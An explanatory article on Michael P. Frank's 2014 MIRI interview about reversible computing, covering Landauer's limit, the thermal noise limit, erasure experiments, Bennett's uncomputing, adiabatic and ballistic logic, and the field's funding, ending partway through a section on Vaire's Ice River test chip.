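# Michael P. Frank's 2014 interview with MIRI on Landauer's limit and reversible computing

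## The interview and the two energy limits it rests on

On 31 January 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published an interview with the computer engineer Michael P. Frank about reversible computing. Reversible computing means computing without discarding information, which in principle lets a machine reuse the energy in its signals instead of turning it into heat. The interviewer was Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. He was talking to engineers about long-term forecasts of computing, some of which assumed nanometre-scale computers, and he wanted to know why such machines appeared to need reversible computing.

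Frank had worked on the subject for most of his career. He completed a doctorate on it at MIT in 1999 and taught at the University of Florida until 2004. By 2014 he held a teaching post at the engineering college run jointly by Florida A&M and Florida State universities, where he mostly supervised final-year student projects. He worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, from 2015 to 2024, then joined Vaire Computing, a startup developing reversible chips. That job gives him a commercial interest in the case he makes, which is worth keeping in mind when reading his recent statements, though the interview predates the job by a decade.

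In MIRI's *Mike Frank on reversible computing*, Muehlhauser asked Frank five questions: what reversible computing is and why small devices would need it, what evidence suggests that anyone could build it, why it had attracted so little money, how the field had developed, and where a newcomer should start. Frank gave no date by which ordinary chips would stop improving, and neither man discussed AI.

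Frank's main argument is that only computers that recover the energy in their bits can keep getting much more energy-efficient. Chips have improved mostly because each bit takes less energy than it used to. That energy cannot keep falling, because random thermal motion would start to flip the bits. Ordinary chips turn all of a bit's energy into heat every time they change it, so their efficiency stops rising once the energy per bit stops falling.

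Frank's argument uses two energy limits that are easy to confuse. Landauer's limit, about 0.018 electronvolts at room temperature, is the least heat that losing one bit of information can release. The noise limit, which Frank puts at about 1 electronvolt, is the energy a bit needs to survive thermal motion. His case against ordinary chips rests mostly on the noise limit.

### Bits, entropy and thermal energy

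A bit in a computer is a physical object with two states that the machine can tell apart, such as a wire at a high or a low voltage. Each of those states covers an enormous number of detailed arrangements, since the atoms of the wire can jiggle in countless ways while the voltage stays high. Physicists call a detailed arrangement a microstate. Entropy measures how much of the detail is unknown. If a system could be in any of W equally likely microstates, its entropy is

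S = k ln W,

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Doubling the number of possible microstates adds k ln 2, which is one bit of entropy.

Multiplying k by the absolute temperature T gives kT, the scale of random thermal energy. In a warm room, at 300 kelvin, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Engineers often use electronvolts (eV) instead of joules. One eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or about 40 kT at room temperature.

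The bit energy is the energy a device uses to represent one bit. For a wire with capacitance C at voltage V it is ½CV². Frank explained in *Introduction to Reversible Computing* (2005) that two decades of gains in chip performance had come mainly from shrinking C, with a further factor of about 25 from cutting V from 5 volts to about 1. There is not much left to shrink, since a wire at 1 volt with a bit energy of 1 eV would hold a charge of just two electrons.

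### Landauer's limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out in 1961 what it costs to lose a bit. Frank derives the result by counting microstates.

The derivation starts from the fact that the basic laws of physics are reversible. Someone who knew the exact microstate of a closed system could work out every earlier one, so two different microstates can never turn into the same microstate. Now take a bit that might be 0 or 1, and suppose that each value covers N microstates. An erasure sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before. The 2N microstates in which the machine might have started must end as 2N different microstates, and yet all of them now count as "the bit is 0". The difference between the old 0 and the old 1 has therefore moved into details that nobody tracks, such as the vibrations of atoms in and around the wire. The entropy of those details has risen by

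k ln 2N − k ln N = k ln 2.

The machine must eventually release this entropy into its surroundings. Temperature is by definition the heat per unit of added entropy, so releasing k ln 2 of entropy at temperature T produces at least kT ln 2 of heat.

At 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 eV, per bit lost. A computer that lost 10¹⁸ bits a second and operated exactly at this limit would give off about 3 milliwatts of heat. Ordinary chips lose bits constantly because each logic gate overwrites its previous output.

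*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (Frank, 2018) corrects one point in the simple version of the argument. A bit that is already random and has no connection to anything else is itself entropy, so pushing it into the surroundings moves entropy without creating any, and a careful process can bring it back. But a computed bit's value follows from other bits in the machine. Once the surroundings have scrambled it, that connection is permanently lost and total entropy has risen by k ln 2. Nearly every bit in a working computer comes from other bits, so the correction doesn't help ordinary computing avoid this increase.

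### Erasing a bit in the laboratory

Nobody tested the limit directly for fifty years, because 10⁻²¹ joules is too little heat to measure in practice. The first test came in 2012 but achieved only partial erasure. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) achieved full erasure in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*. They calculated the work from a particle's path and the forces on it, so they didn't need to measure heat.

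Their bit was a fluorescent bead, 200 nanometres across, in water. A camera located the bead every 10 milliseconds, and a computer applied voltages that pushed it as though it sat in a landscape of two valleys, 5 micrometres apart, with a hill of 13 kT between them. The valley that held the bead gave the bit's value. To erase the bit, the team lowered the hill, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the hill again and removed the tilt, so that the bead ended in the right-hand valley wherever it had started. In a control run without the tilt, the bead ended in either valley at random, so the number of possible states stayed at two.

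Fast cycles take more work than slow ones, so the team ran cycles of several lengths and extrapolated to infinitely slow ones. Full erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with a predicted 0.69 kT. The experiment is persuasive because the control, which used almost the same manipulations but lost no information, took only 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Some single cycles fell below the limit because the bead's random motion sometimes helps, but the limit applies to the average. The figures include only the work on the bead, not the energy used by the laser, camera and computer.

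Later experiments have used faster bits. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a tiny cantilever that vibrates about a thousand times a second in air at room temperature. The team had already come within 1% of Landauer's limit with slow erasures, which lasted about a hundred times as long as the cantilever takes to settle. Shorter erasures take more work, and the excess over the limit is inversely proportional to their duration. The team's fit gives roughly 1.1 kT for an erasure lasting ten vibrations, or about 9 milliseconds.

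*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes an apparent exception: an experiment that erased a bit using less than kT ln 2 of energy. The result is consistent with the counting argument because the bit's two values covered different numbers of microstates. Moving everything into the value with more microstates compresses the possibilities by less than a factor of two.

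The newest result comes from a much colder device. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) studied a vortex in a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin (−269 °C). The vortex is a whirlpool of current that carries one unit of magnetic flux. Flaws in the film give it pairs of resting places a few nanometres apart, which can serve as 0 and 1. The team pushed the vortex back and forth with an alternating current and tracked it with a magnetic sensor on a fine tip. In the best case, the work for a round trip fell to four times Landauer's limit.

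A true erasure must start from an unknown state, which the team's measurement method did not allow. The figure of about five times the limit therefore comes from a simulation, averaged over 1,000 runs, at a drive frequency of 150 kilohertz. One of the simulations also supports Frank's point about random bits. In that simulation, when the push fades slowly enough for the vortex to resume wandering between its two places, the entropy flows back out of the surroundings and the net work drops well below the limit.

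Five times Landauer's limit at 4.2 kelvin is only 2 × 10⁻²² joules, but that excludes the energy needed for refrigeration. For each joule it removes from the film, even a perfect refrigerator releases 300/4.2, or about 71, joules into the room. The total energy used is therefore at least 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, or 0.09 eV, which is five times Landauer's limit at room temperature. Real refrigerators use more. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, an article for the technology site TechRadar, also says that cooling considerably reduces the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

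### The noise limit

Even with ideal refrigeration included, 0.09 eV is far below the 1 eV that Frank calls the minimum for a reliable irreversible device. But the vortex pairs that use the least energy are not reliable, because the vortex jumps between its two places on its own several thousand times a second.

The chance that thermal motion gives a device an energy E falls off as e^(−E/kT). Suppose a machine performs 10¹⁸ bit operations a second with a bit energy of 40 kT, or about 1 eV. If the chance of an error in each operation is about e⁻⁴⁰, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, the machine makes about four errors a second. At 10 kT it would make about 45 trillion a second. In his 2005 paper Frank used 100 kT, about 2.6 eV, for which the chance is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The same machine would then run for nearly 10¹⁸ years between errors.

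The exact figure depends only weakly on the error rate one tolerates. Making a bit ten times more reliable takes another 2.3 kT, so any sensible standard for a general-purpose processor puts the figure in the tens of kT.

The same rule applies to the vortices. Fridman and colleagues assume in their model that a vortex makes 10¹² attempts a second to cross the barrier between its resting places. On that assumption, the leaky pairs have barriers of about 19 kT. In another pair, with a barrier of about 41 kT, a vortex would jump by itself about once in twelve days. A third pair, with a barrier of about 131 kT, would in practice hold its bit forever. This pair also turned the most energy into heat when the team drove it.

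In Frank's account, an ordinary gate changes a bit by abruptly connecting a wire to the power supply or to ground, which turns roughly all of the bit's energy into heat. At 1 eV, each operation dissipates about 56 times Landauer's limit, and the machine with 10¹⁸ operations a second gives off 0.16 watts instead of 3 milliwatts. Jun and colleagues put the lowest switching energies in the computers of 2014 at about 1,000 kT. Frank told Muehlhauser that the 1 eV minimum applies, "full stop, end of story", to superconductors, carbon nanotubes, light-based devices and anything else.

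This is too strong as physics. The bead in the feedback trap sat behind an energy barrier of 13 kT, and erasing its bit took 0.71 kT. The cantilever's barrier was 12.5 kT, and the result was similar. Both erasures were irreversible in Frank's sense, but they turned only a small part of the barrier energy into heat because the experimenters changed the energy landscape gradually. The strict minimum for an irreversible operation is Landauer's limit. The 1 eV figure applies to devices that switch abruptly, as nearly all present ones do. Frank was more careful in 2005, when he wrote that irreversible operations "typically" lose about the signal energy.

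The correction weakens his conclusion less than one might expect. A chip that changed its bits gradually enough to save most of their energy would already be using the main technique of reversible computing. If it still discarded information, it would gain at most a factor of about 56.

### Ways around the noise limit

Frank argued in 2005 that using weaker bits and correcting their errors does not get around the limit, because the energy of the whole encoded bit counts, and the extra bits cancel the saving. A simple code that stores each bit three times and takes a majority vote supports his argument. An error requires two copies to fail, so each copy needs about 20.5 kT to match the reliability of a single 40 kT bit. The three copies together need about 62 kT, which is more than the single bit needs.

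But this is a poor code. Communication engineers use codes that protect hundreds of bits together, and these can bring the signal energy per useful bit far below 40 kT, so Frank's reply fails for sending data. His reply is stronger for logic, because a decoder has to carry out many bit operations for every bit it repairs, and each operation uses energy and can itself go wrong. Frank gave no calculation to show that the decoder always uses at least as much energy as the code saves, so his reply is a good rule of thumb for processors but hasn't been proven.

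Cooling the chip lowers the noise limit, which is proportional to temperature, but the energy used by the refrigerator cancels the saving. At 4.2 kelvin, a bit of 40 kT holds only about 0.014 eV. Even a perfect refrigerator, however, releases 71 times as much heat into the room as it removes from the chip, which brings the total back to about 1 eV, the same as without cooling. Frank made this point in 2005, and he is right that the room's temperature is what matters for a machine that releases its heat into a room. A computer in naturally cold surroundings, such as deep space, would benefit from the lower limit, but his claim covers only room-temperature environments.

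The remaining case is analog computing, which represents a number with a continuously varying quantity, such as a current, instead of a string of bits. Analog computers are physical systems, so thermodynamics applies to them too. In *Back to the Future*, an extended version of his 2017 *IEEE Spectrum* article, Frank (2018) says that analog devices and spike-based ones, which imitate the pulses of nerve cells, will also reach a limit unless they are reversible.

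This is true, but it shows only that *some* limit exists, not that the limit is 1 eV per operation. The noise limit comes from demanding almost perfect reliability, which some calculations don't need. An operation that may fail once in a thousand tries needs about 7 kT, roughly a sixth of Frank's figure. One analog step can also replace many digital ones, as when several currents add up on a single wire. The advantage shrinks as the required precision rises, because each further bit requires twice the signal amplitude over the same noise, and so four times the energy. Analog devices can therefore beat 1 eV where rough answers will do, which is a real but limited exception to the interview's "end of story".

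## How reversible and adiabatic computing would avoid the limits

Frank proposes to avoid the two limits by keeping the bit energy high enough to withstand noise but no longer turning it into heat. A bit may hold 1 eV or 1,000 eV, provided the machine recovers nearly all of it when the bit changes. This requires logic that never discards information and circuits that move charge gradually.

### Two kinds of reversibility

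An operation is logically reversible if the state after it always determines the state before it. Adding 5 to a number is logically reversible because subtracting 5 restores the old value, but setting a number to 0 is not, because the result is the same whatever the old value was. A physical process is thermodynamically reversible if it creates no entropy. Real devices can only approach this, since they all have some friction or electrical resistance.

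A computer can't be thermodynamically reversible unless it is logically reversible, because losing a computed bit creates entropy. But logical reversibility isn't enough. Suppose a circuit's design guarantees that a wire holds 0, and the circuit then sets the wire to 1 by connecting it abruptly to the power supply. The operation loses no information, but it still dissipates roughly the bit energy as heat.

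### Bennett's method

Ordinary programs constantly discard information, so it isn't obvious that a machine that never did so could calculate anything useful. Landauer noticed in 1961 that a machine could save whatever it would otherwise discard, but he thought this only postponed the erasure until the memory filled up. Two years later Yves Lecerf described a machine that ran forwards and then backwards, which cleared its saved records but also cleared the answer. As Frank and Ammer (2017) recount in *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes*, Lecerf was working on a question in pure logic and seems not to have known that his machine had anything to do with heat.

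Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, supplied the missing step in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973): the machine copies the answer before it runs backwards. The example below uses this method to compute 3² + 4². It has three scratch registers, P, Q and R, and an output register, all of which start at 0. The inputs 3 and 4 stay in memory throughout.

| Step | P | Q | R | Output |
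|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3² to P | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 4² to Q | 9 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Add P + Q to R | 9 | 16 | 25 | 0 |
| Copy: add R to the output | 9 | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| Subtract P + Q from R | 9 | 16 | 0 | 25 |
| Subtract 4² from Q | 9 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Subtract 3² from P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The last three steps uncompute the scratch work. Setting P to 0 directly would have been an erasure, because that instruction clears P whatever it holds. Subtracting 3² clears P only because P holds 9, and adding 3² would restore the 9. The copying step is also reversible, because the output register always starts at 0.

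The machine ends with 3, 4 and 25, and its scratch registers are ready for the next job. It has to keep the inputs because 25 could also have come from 0² + 5². When the answer determines the input, a longer version of Bennett's method can remove the input too. If the user later wants to reuse the space that holds the answer, clearing it may require an erasure, but the amount erased depends on the length of the answer, not the length of the calculation.

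### What uncomputing costs

Bennett calculated how many steps a reversible Turing machine needs. A Turing machine is the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. If the ordinary machine takes v steps and gives an answer λ symbols long, the reversible one takes 4v + 4λ + 5 steps. The fourfold increase arises because Bennett splits each step into two simpler ones, and running backwards doubles the number again. Memory is the bigger problem, because the machine needs a record of every step until it starts to run backwards. A job of a billion steps that once fit in a thousand tape squares now needs about a billion more squares.

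In 1989 Bennett reduced the memory by dividing the job into segments and saving the machine's complete state, a checkpoint, at the ends of only some of them. The machine creates a checkpoint by running forwards from the previous one and removes it by running the same segment backwards, so it must hold the previous checkpoint both times. Advancing two segments takes three runs: the machine creates checkpoint 1, uses it to create checkpoint 2, and then removes checkpoint 1. Repeating the pattern with those three runs as a single move advances the machine four segments in nine runs, and repeating it again advances the machine eight segments in 27. Each doubling of the distance triples the work but needs room for only one more checkpoint. A job of 1,024 segments takes 59,049 runs and never holds more than 11 checkpoints.

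The running time of Bennett's scheme grows as the 1.58th power of the job's length. The scheme uses as few checkpoints as possible, but it was not known whether a faster scheme could use equally few until Yokoyama (2026) proved in *The Exact Growth Rate of Space-Optimal Reversible Pebbling on Chains* that the best exponent is about 1.33. For the job of 1,024 segments, Yokoyama's formulas give about 27,000 runs with the same 11 checkpoints, less than half of Bennett's figure. Machines with spare memory can run faster still by saving more checkpoints.

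At the other extreme, Lange, McKenzie and Tapp (1997), in *Reversible space equals deterministic space*, showed that a reversible machine needs essentially no more memory than an ordinary one. Their machine keeps no history, so to recover an earlier state it searches through all the states that could have led to the present one, as a person can explore a maze by keeping one hand on the wall. The search can take exponentially long, so the result matters more to theory than to engineering. Buhrman, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation*, later combined the two methods, using the maze search to get from one checkpoint to the next, which gives a range of compromises between time and memory.

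Frank and Josephine Ammer asked whether a cleverer method could avoid both the extra time and the extra memory. They proved that none can in a restricted setting, where the machine may consult an "oracle", a black box that answers questions in a single step. Their oracle imitates repeated application of a function that is easy to compute but hard to undo. If an ordinary machine takes T steps and uses S bits of memory, a reversible machine that takes only a constant factor longer needs at least on the order of S log(T/S) bits. Frank and Ammer concede that results about oracles don't carry over to computers in general, and they note that many particular calculations have reversible versions with no overhead. In the interview, Frank claimed only that general reversible computing "probably" requires some extra time or memory.

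### Charging a wire gradually

Bennett's method takes care of the information. Recovering the energy is a matter of how the circuit charges its wires.

When an ordinary gate sets a wire to 1, it connects the wire to a supply at the full voltage V. A charge of CV flows, where C is the wire's capacitance, and the supply delivers CV × V = CV² of energy. Half of that, ½CV², is stored on the wire. The other ½CV² turns into heat in the transistor, however low its resistance, because a lower resistance makes the current larger but briefer. When the gate later connects the wire to ground, the ½CV² on the wire becomes heat as well.

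An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually instead, over a time τ, so that the wire's voltage stays close behind it. The current is then roughly constant at CV/τ. A current I through a resistance R produces heat at the rate I²R, so over the whole ramp the loss is

(CV/τ)² × R × τ = (RC/τ) CV².

The product RC is the time the wire naturally takes to charge, and the formula holds when τ is much longer than that. If τ is 100 RC, the loss is CV²/100, one-fiftieth of the CV²/2 lost in the abrupt switch. To empty the wire, the circuit lowers the supply voltage just as gradually, and the charge flows back into the supply.

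In a circuit made of switches, this technique depends on logical reversibility. The ramp has to start at the voltage the wire already has, or charge will rush through the switch when it closes. A circuit that no longer has a record of whether a wire holds 0 or 1 can't reliably start the ramp at the right voltage. If the starting voltage is wrong, the circuit loses the whole ½CV², which is far more than Landauer's limit.

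Saving energy this way means running more slowly. Doubling τ halves both the energy lost in each operation and the number of operations per second, so the power, which is energy per second, falls to a quarter. A fixed job then draws a quarter of the power for twice as long, which halves its electricity bill. Two such chips running side by side at half speed would match the original chip's output on half its power.

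Frank and Ammer argue that cutting the energy per operation by a factor F takes at least F times as many devices to do the same work in the same time. It therefore makes no economic sense to raise F above the ratio of a machine's lifetime power and cooling costs to its hardware cost. If these costs are about equal, adiabatic circuits offer little benefit, however well they work.

The slowdown can also be severe. For a chip technology with 0.18-micrometre features, Frank estimated in 2005 that an adiabatic operation lost about 0.003 eV for each kilohertz of operating frequency, or 3,000 eV at 1 gigahertz. The circuit would have to slow to about 6 kilohertz to reach Landauer's limit, even if nothing else wasted energy.

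Each reversible step dissipates some energy at any practical speed, so uncomputing everything isn't always the best policy. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, calculated the mixture of uncomputing and erasing that dissipates the least energy for a long job with limited memory. Take a machine with room for four checkpoints, where erasing one dissipates as much energy as eight reversible moves. The best schedule advances four segments with nine reversible moves and then erases one old checkpoint, which dissipates as much energy as 17 moves in total. Erasing every old checkpoint would dissipate as much as 36 moves over the same distance. A machine that never erased could get no further than eight segments if it had to finish with only the final checkpoint in memory. If an erasure dissipates no more energy than a reversible move, the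 machine should erase every old checkpoint. The most efficient computer would therefore be mostly reversible, and the best proportion of erasures falls as reversible steps dissipate less energy.

### An OR gate that loses no information

Textbooks often call AND and OR irreversible operations. An OR gate takes two input bits and outputs 1 if at least one is 1. Three different pairs of inputs produce an output of 1, so it seems the gate must lose information.

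Frank (2018), in *Generalized Reversible Computing*, argues that this compares the wrong things. Landauer's limit concerns the state of the whole device before and after an operation, and a real gate still has its inputs afterwards. Suppose that the output wire Q is certain to start at 0. The four possible starting states, written in the order A, B, Q, then change as follows:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
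| 000 | 000 |
| 010 | 011 |
| 100 | 101 |
| 110 | 111 |

All four final states are different, so the operation loses no information. If Q could also start at 1, there would be eight starting states but still only four final ones, and the gate would lose information. The same reasoning applies to AND. It also implies that the NOT gate in an ordinary chip is irreversible because it overwrites its old output, although textbooks class NOT as reversible.

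Frank calls such operations conditionally reversible and proves that they have no minimum heat if their condition always holds. A small chance of failure raises the minimum only slightly. If Q wrongly starts at 1 in 1% of cases, independently of the inputs, the gate loses an average of 0.08 bits, and the minimum heat is 8% of Landauer's limit. Earlier theory focused on gates that are reversible for every starting state, such as the Toffoli gate, which flips its third bit when the other two are both 1. Those gates need much more complicated adiabatic circuits.

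Two-level adiabatic logic (2LAL), which Frank invented in 2000, performs the conditional OR with ordinary transistors. Two electronic switches sit side by side between a driving wire D and the output Q. Input A closes one of them when it is 1, and input B closes the other. The gate works in three stages, as Frank describes them:

1. D and Q both start at 0. The inputs A and B change gradually to their new values, which sets the switches. No charge flows between D and Q, because they are at the same voltage.
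2. D rises gradually to 1. If either switch is closed, Q rises with it. If both are open, Q stays at 0. Q now holds A OR B.
3. Once later gates have used the result, D falls gradually back to 0, and any charge on Q returns to the supply. Q is 0 again, and the inputs can safely change.

Instead of going through the third stage, the circuit can uncompute A and B while D is still high. Both switches then open and Q keeps its value, so the circuit also serves as a memory. Another part of the circuit must later uncompute Q, and the designer must ensure that the information needed to do so still exists. A second copy of the circuit produces the opposite of Q, which the switches in later gates need. The complete gate has eight transistors.

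Researchers took over twenty years to arrive at this design. In 1978, Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli at MIT proposed that coils and capacitors could pass energy back and forth between the parts of a logic circuit. In the mid-1980s, Charles Seitz and colleagues at Caltech let many gates share a few coils outside the chip, but they didn't show that their circuits could compute every logical function. Koller and Athas showed this in the early 1990s for circuits without memory. In 1993, Saed Younis and Tom Knight at MIT added memory, which made adiabatic circuits fully general, although a small flaw wasted energy until Frank's group fixed it later in the decade. 2LAL does the same job with a simpler design.

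Frank told MIRI that 2LAL circuits lost as little as 1 eV per transistor per cycle in detailed simulations at the University of Florida. Leakage set this minimum. Transistors let a little current through even when they are off, and a longer cycle gives it more time to flow. Slowing the circuit reduces the loss from resistance but increases the loss from leakage, so beyond some point the total loss rises. Transistors that leak less would lower the minimum.

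One eV was only about 0.001% of the bit energy in that technology, which must therefore have been around 100,000 eV. This energy recovery is impressive, but 1 eV is still well above Landauer's limit, and the figure is for a single transistor. At that rate the eight-transistor OR gate would lose about 8 eV per cycle, which is more than the 1 eV that Frank gives as the minimum for an *irreversible* operation. The simulations show that 2LAL can greatly outperform ordinary circuits made from the same transistors, but not that it can go below the limit that Frank says will stop ordinary chips.

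### Ballistic computing

Adiabatic circuits have to run slowly because an outside supply pushes every step against electrical resistance. Fredkin and Toffoli also imagined a machine that runs without being pushed, in which the bits are billiard balls that roll across a frictionless table and do logic by bouncing off one another. In *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (1982), Bennett accepted that such a machine could in principle run at a finite speed with no errors and no loss of energy. His own early examples instead moved by random thermal jostling with a slight push forwards, as happens when a cell copies its DNA. According to Frank's 2005 paper, DNA copying adds about 1,000 nucleotides a second and uses roughly 40 kT for each.

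In the interview, Frank compared ballistic computing to a polished ball coasting along a channel cut through a solid block. The ball's position stands for the state of the whole computer, and the channel's walls stand for the hardware, which allows only one next state. A long calculation is a long channel with many twists and no forks. For Frank, the fundamental question is whether a machine can coast through that many turns without losing much of its initial energy.

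A 2LAL circuit gets its energy and timing from the supply, which sends energy out to the gates and takes it back in every cycle. The supply raises and lowers D on a fixed schedule, so if it paused, the calculation would pause too. The ball, by contrast, gets its energy at the start and carries it from step to step. It needs no outside clock and has no built-in reason to go slowly, but nothing keeps it on time. Thumann and Soloveichik point out that ballistic machines have to be isolated from thermal noise, whereas a clocked circuit can stay in contact with its warm surroundings.

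Frank's evidence that ballistic computing is possible was indirect. A tiny crystal spinning or vibrating in empty space can go through billions of cycles while losing almost no energy, but it only repeats one simple motion. A roller coaster follows a more complicated path, but not for long. A ballistic computer would have many interacting parts that would have to stay in step as they coast. Frank speculated that a quantum effect, in which constant monitoring holds a system to its course, might keep them in step, but said he didn't know whether it would work. As of 2014, he said, nobody had a complete and realistic model of such a machine.

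## Whether a reversible computer can be built

Frank told MIRI in 2014 that he expected efficient reversible computing to turn out to be possible, but he didn't claim that anyone had shown it. He thought science had not yet settled whether a machine with many interacting parts can coast through a long calculation. He said he was optimistic because nobody had soundly proved it impossible. He called efficient reversible computing "one of the most difficult, hard-core engineering challenges of our time" and thought the engineering would be far harder than many of the field's early enthusiasts had anticipated.

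As a modest first step, Frank proposed building any physical system that coasts along a long, complicated path with no forks, whether or not it computes anything useful.

### The evidence in 2014

Frank's best laboratory evidence came from adiabatic switching. Experimenters had charged capacitors gradually and found that slower charging loses less energy, as theory predicts. Frank admitted that external resonators drove the circuits, so the experiments did not test complete systems, and that a good resonator is hard to design.

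The missing resonator matters because it could lose far more energy than the logic does. In the 2LAL simulations, each transistor lost about 1 eV of some 100,000 eV per cycle, but Frank noted in a talk, *The Reversible Computing Question* (2005), that the simulations left out losses in the power supply. A resonator that lost a thousandth of the energy passing through it would add about 100 eV per transistor per cycle.

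Frank's other evidence was that an isolated crystal can spin or vibrate for billions of cycles, slowed in the end only by the faint gravitational waves it emits. *Why I Believe that Reversible Computing Should be a High Priority*, a position paper (Frank, 2005), gave vibrating crystals a quality factor of 10¹⁴, meaning they lose about one part in 10¹⁴ of their energy per cycle. Such a crystal, holding 100,000 eV, would lose a billionth of an electronvolt per cycle, which is 18 million times less than Landauer's limit.

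Frank admitted that the crystal moves too simply to compute anything, and it also doesn't drive a circuit. When a resonator powers a logic circuit, the circuit pushes back on it, and if the push depends on the data, the resonator's timing becomes uncertain. That uncertainty is entropy, so it counts as a loss. In the position paper, Frank wanted to see a complete model of a clock and its logic that kept a high quality factor while computing something non-trivial.

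He also mentioned time crystals, which were then a controversial proposal for systems that cycle forever in their lowest energy state. Physicists have since ruled these out for ordinary matter at rest, and the time crystals made in laboratories generally need an outside drive.

Frank's talk gives a more general reason, and a good one, to think that no law of physics forbids a reversible computer. In quantum theory, the entropy of an isolated system grows, in effect, only because people lose track of the details. A reversible computer doesn't need anyone to track all of them, since it only has to ensure that nearly every microstate of one logical state ends up somewhere inside the correct next one. But the talk also lists ways for energy to escape, including radiation, vibrations in the material and reflections where a signal meets a change in the wiring. An engineer would have to block nearly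 all of them.

### Arguments that it is impossible

Frank told MIRI that he had listed about 15 mistaken arguments against reversible computing in one of his talks. He thought two had done particular harm because people attributed them to famous scientists.

According to the first objection, John von Neumann proved that every binary decision must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. Frank traced this claim to a brief remark in a lecture, with no published analysis behind it. He replied that most decisions in a computer are determined by their inputs. A circuit that checks whether 7 is larger than 5 creates no new uncertainty, and if it keeps the 7 and the 5, it loses no information either. If a program needs a random decision, the machine can take in a random bit from its surroundings, which moves entropy without creating any. The reply is sound, since it follows from the same counting of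 microstates that gives Landauer's limit. Frank also believed that von Neumann would have agreed at once, but that is a guess.

The second argument appeals to Claude Shannon, who founded information theory. Shannon showed that the most information a noisy channel can carry, in bits per second, is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the range of frequencies available, S the signal power and N the noise power. Faster communication through the same channel therefore takes a stronger signal. Frank searched Shannon's collected works and found nothing about how much of that power must turn into heat. The formula says how much power has to arrive, and a receiver could in principle read the signal and then recover its energy. So Shannon's theorem is no obstacle, though it gives no help in building such a receiver.

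Thermal noise is a more serious worry, but it mainly limits the energy a bit must *hold*. If one operation in r goes wrong, and the machine then loses its whole bit energy of kT ln r, as Frank supposed in his 2005 talk, the average loss per operation is

(kT ln r)/r.

At a bit energy of 40 kT, the average loss is less than 10⁻¹⁵ kT. A reliable machine therefore doesn't have to dissipate much heat, provided that it can recover the bit energy when no error occurs.

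Frank partly conceded the objection that reversible computing takes too much time, memory and hardware. In his position paper, he accepted that this was true of 2005 chips. He expected reversible computing's cost advantage to grow from nothing to perhaps a factor of 1,000 or more over several decades, as devices and resonators improved.

Other critics have attacked the theory itself. Some said it assumes that a computer is near thermal equilibrium, which a working computer is not. Frank and Shukla reply in *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) that the derivation needs only an outside heat sink at some definite temperature, whatever is happening inside the machine. Others point out that a careful process can erase an isolated random bit without creating entropy, and conclude that computing on related bits can't be both logically and thermodynamically reversible. Frank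 and Shukla accept the calculation for the isolated bit but deny that it applies to computed bits.

They also concede that reversible logic may not be the only way to compute with very little heat, because a machine could in theory change the state of an entire circuit at once instead of working gate by gate. The known scheme for doing this seems to take exponentially longer as the circuit grows, so it isn't a practical alternative.

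Frank's replies to these arguments are convincing, but they don't show that a reversible computer can be built, because people may be unable to build a machine even if it is consistent with every law of physics. In 2005 Frank proposed a fair test: building a prototype that dissipates well under kT ln 2 per logic operation, including the clock's dissipation, while performing a non-trivial computation. He added that if the attempt failed for some unknown reason, the failure would be an important discovery about physics.

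Simulations have come closer to this standard than hardware has. *Fundamental Energy Limits and Reversible Computing Revisited* (Frank, 2017) describes a design by Ralph Merkle and colleagues for mechanical logic made from molecule-sized rotating parts. In simulation, a pair of its locks, which serve as logic gates, dissipated about 4 × 10⁻²⁶ joules per cycle at 100 megahertz, or 74,000 times less than Landauer's limit. This is useful evidence against a hidden barrier at kT ln 2. But nobody can yet manufacture the parts, which have to be correct to the atom, and the simulation covered only two locks, not a whole computer.

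### Why money was scarce

Frank blamed the shortage of research money largely on these misconceptions. Whenever someone refuted one argument, he said, the sceptics produced another, and he suspected that some of them didn't want to admit a mistake. He thought many would believe in reversible computing only when they saw a commercially successful machine, but nobody could build one without money. Frank said that with funding he might have gone back to study quantum theory and worked on the problem himself, but he had a family to support.

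This is probably only part of the explanation. Frank said in 2005 that reversible computing had no cost advantage at the time, and that a complete solution would probably take at least ten years even if the semiconductor industry devoted its entire research budget to it. A funder could accept all his physics and still prefer ordinary chips, which were improving every year. He was asking for "at least a few percent" of research budgets, which is a large share for a technology with such a distant payoff.

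Reversible computing did later receive funding. *The Reversible Computing (RC) Scaling Path*, a talk about research at Sandia, credits support from the laboratory itself, the US Department of Energy and the Department of Defense. Clarke reports in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that Vaire, the startup where Frank now works, had raised $4.5 million by July 2024. That is enough for test chips but very little by the chip industry's standards.

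### The Ice River chip

Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, partly addresses the weakness that Frank admitted in 2014 by putting the resonator on the chip, next to the logic it drives. In *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Frank told Science News that no earlier physical chip had combined reversible logic with an oscillating power supply on board, and that neither can save a meaningful amount of energy on its own. Vaire had the chip made in an ordinary 22-nanometre CMOS process. It contains simple circuits, including an adder and a shift register, which passes bits along a row of memory cells.

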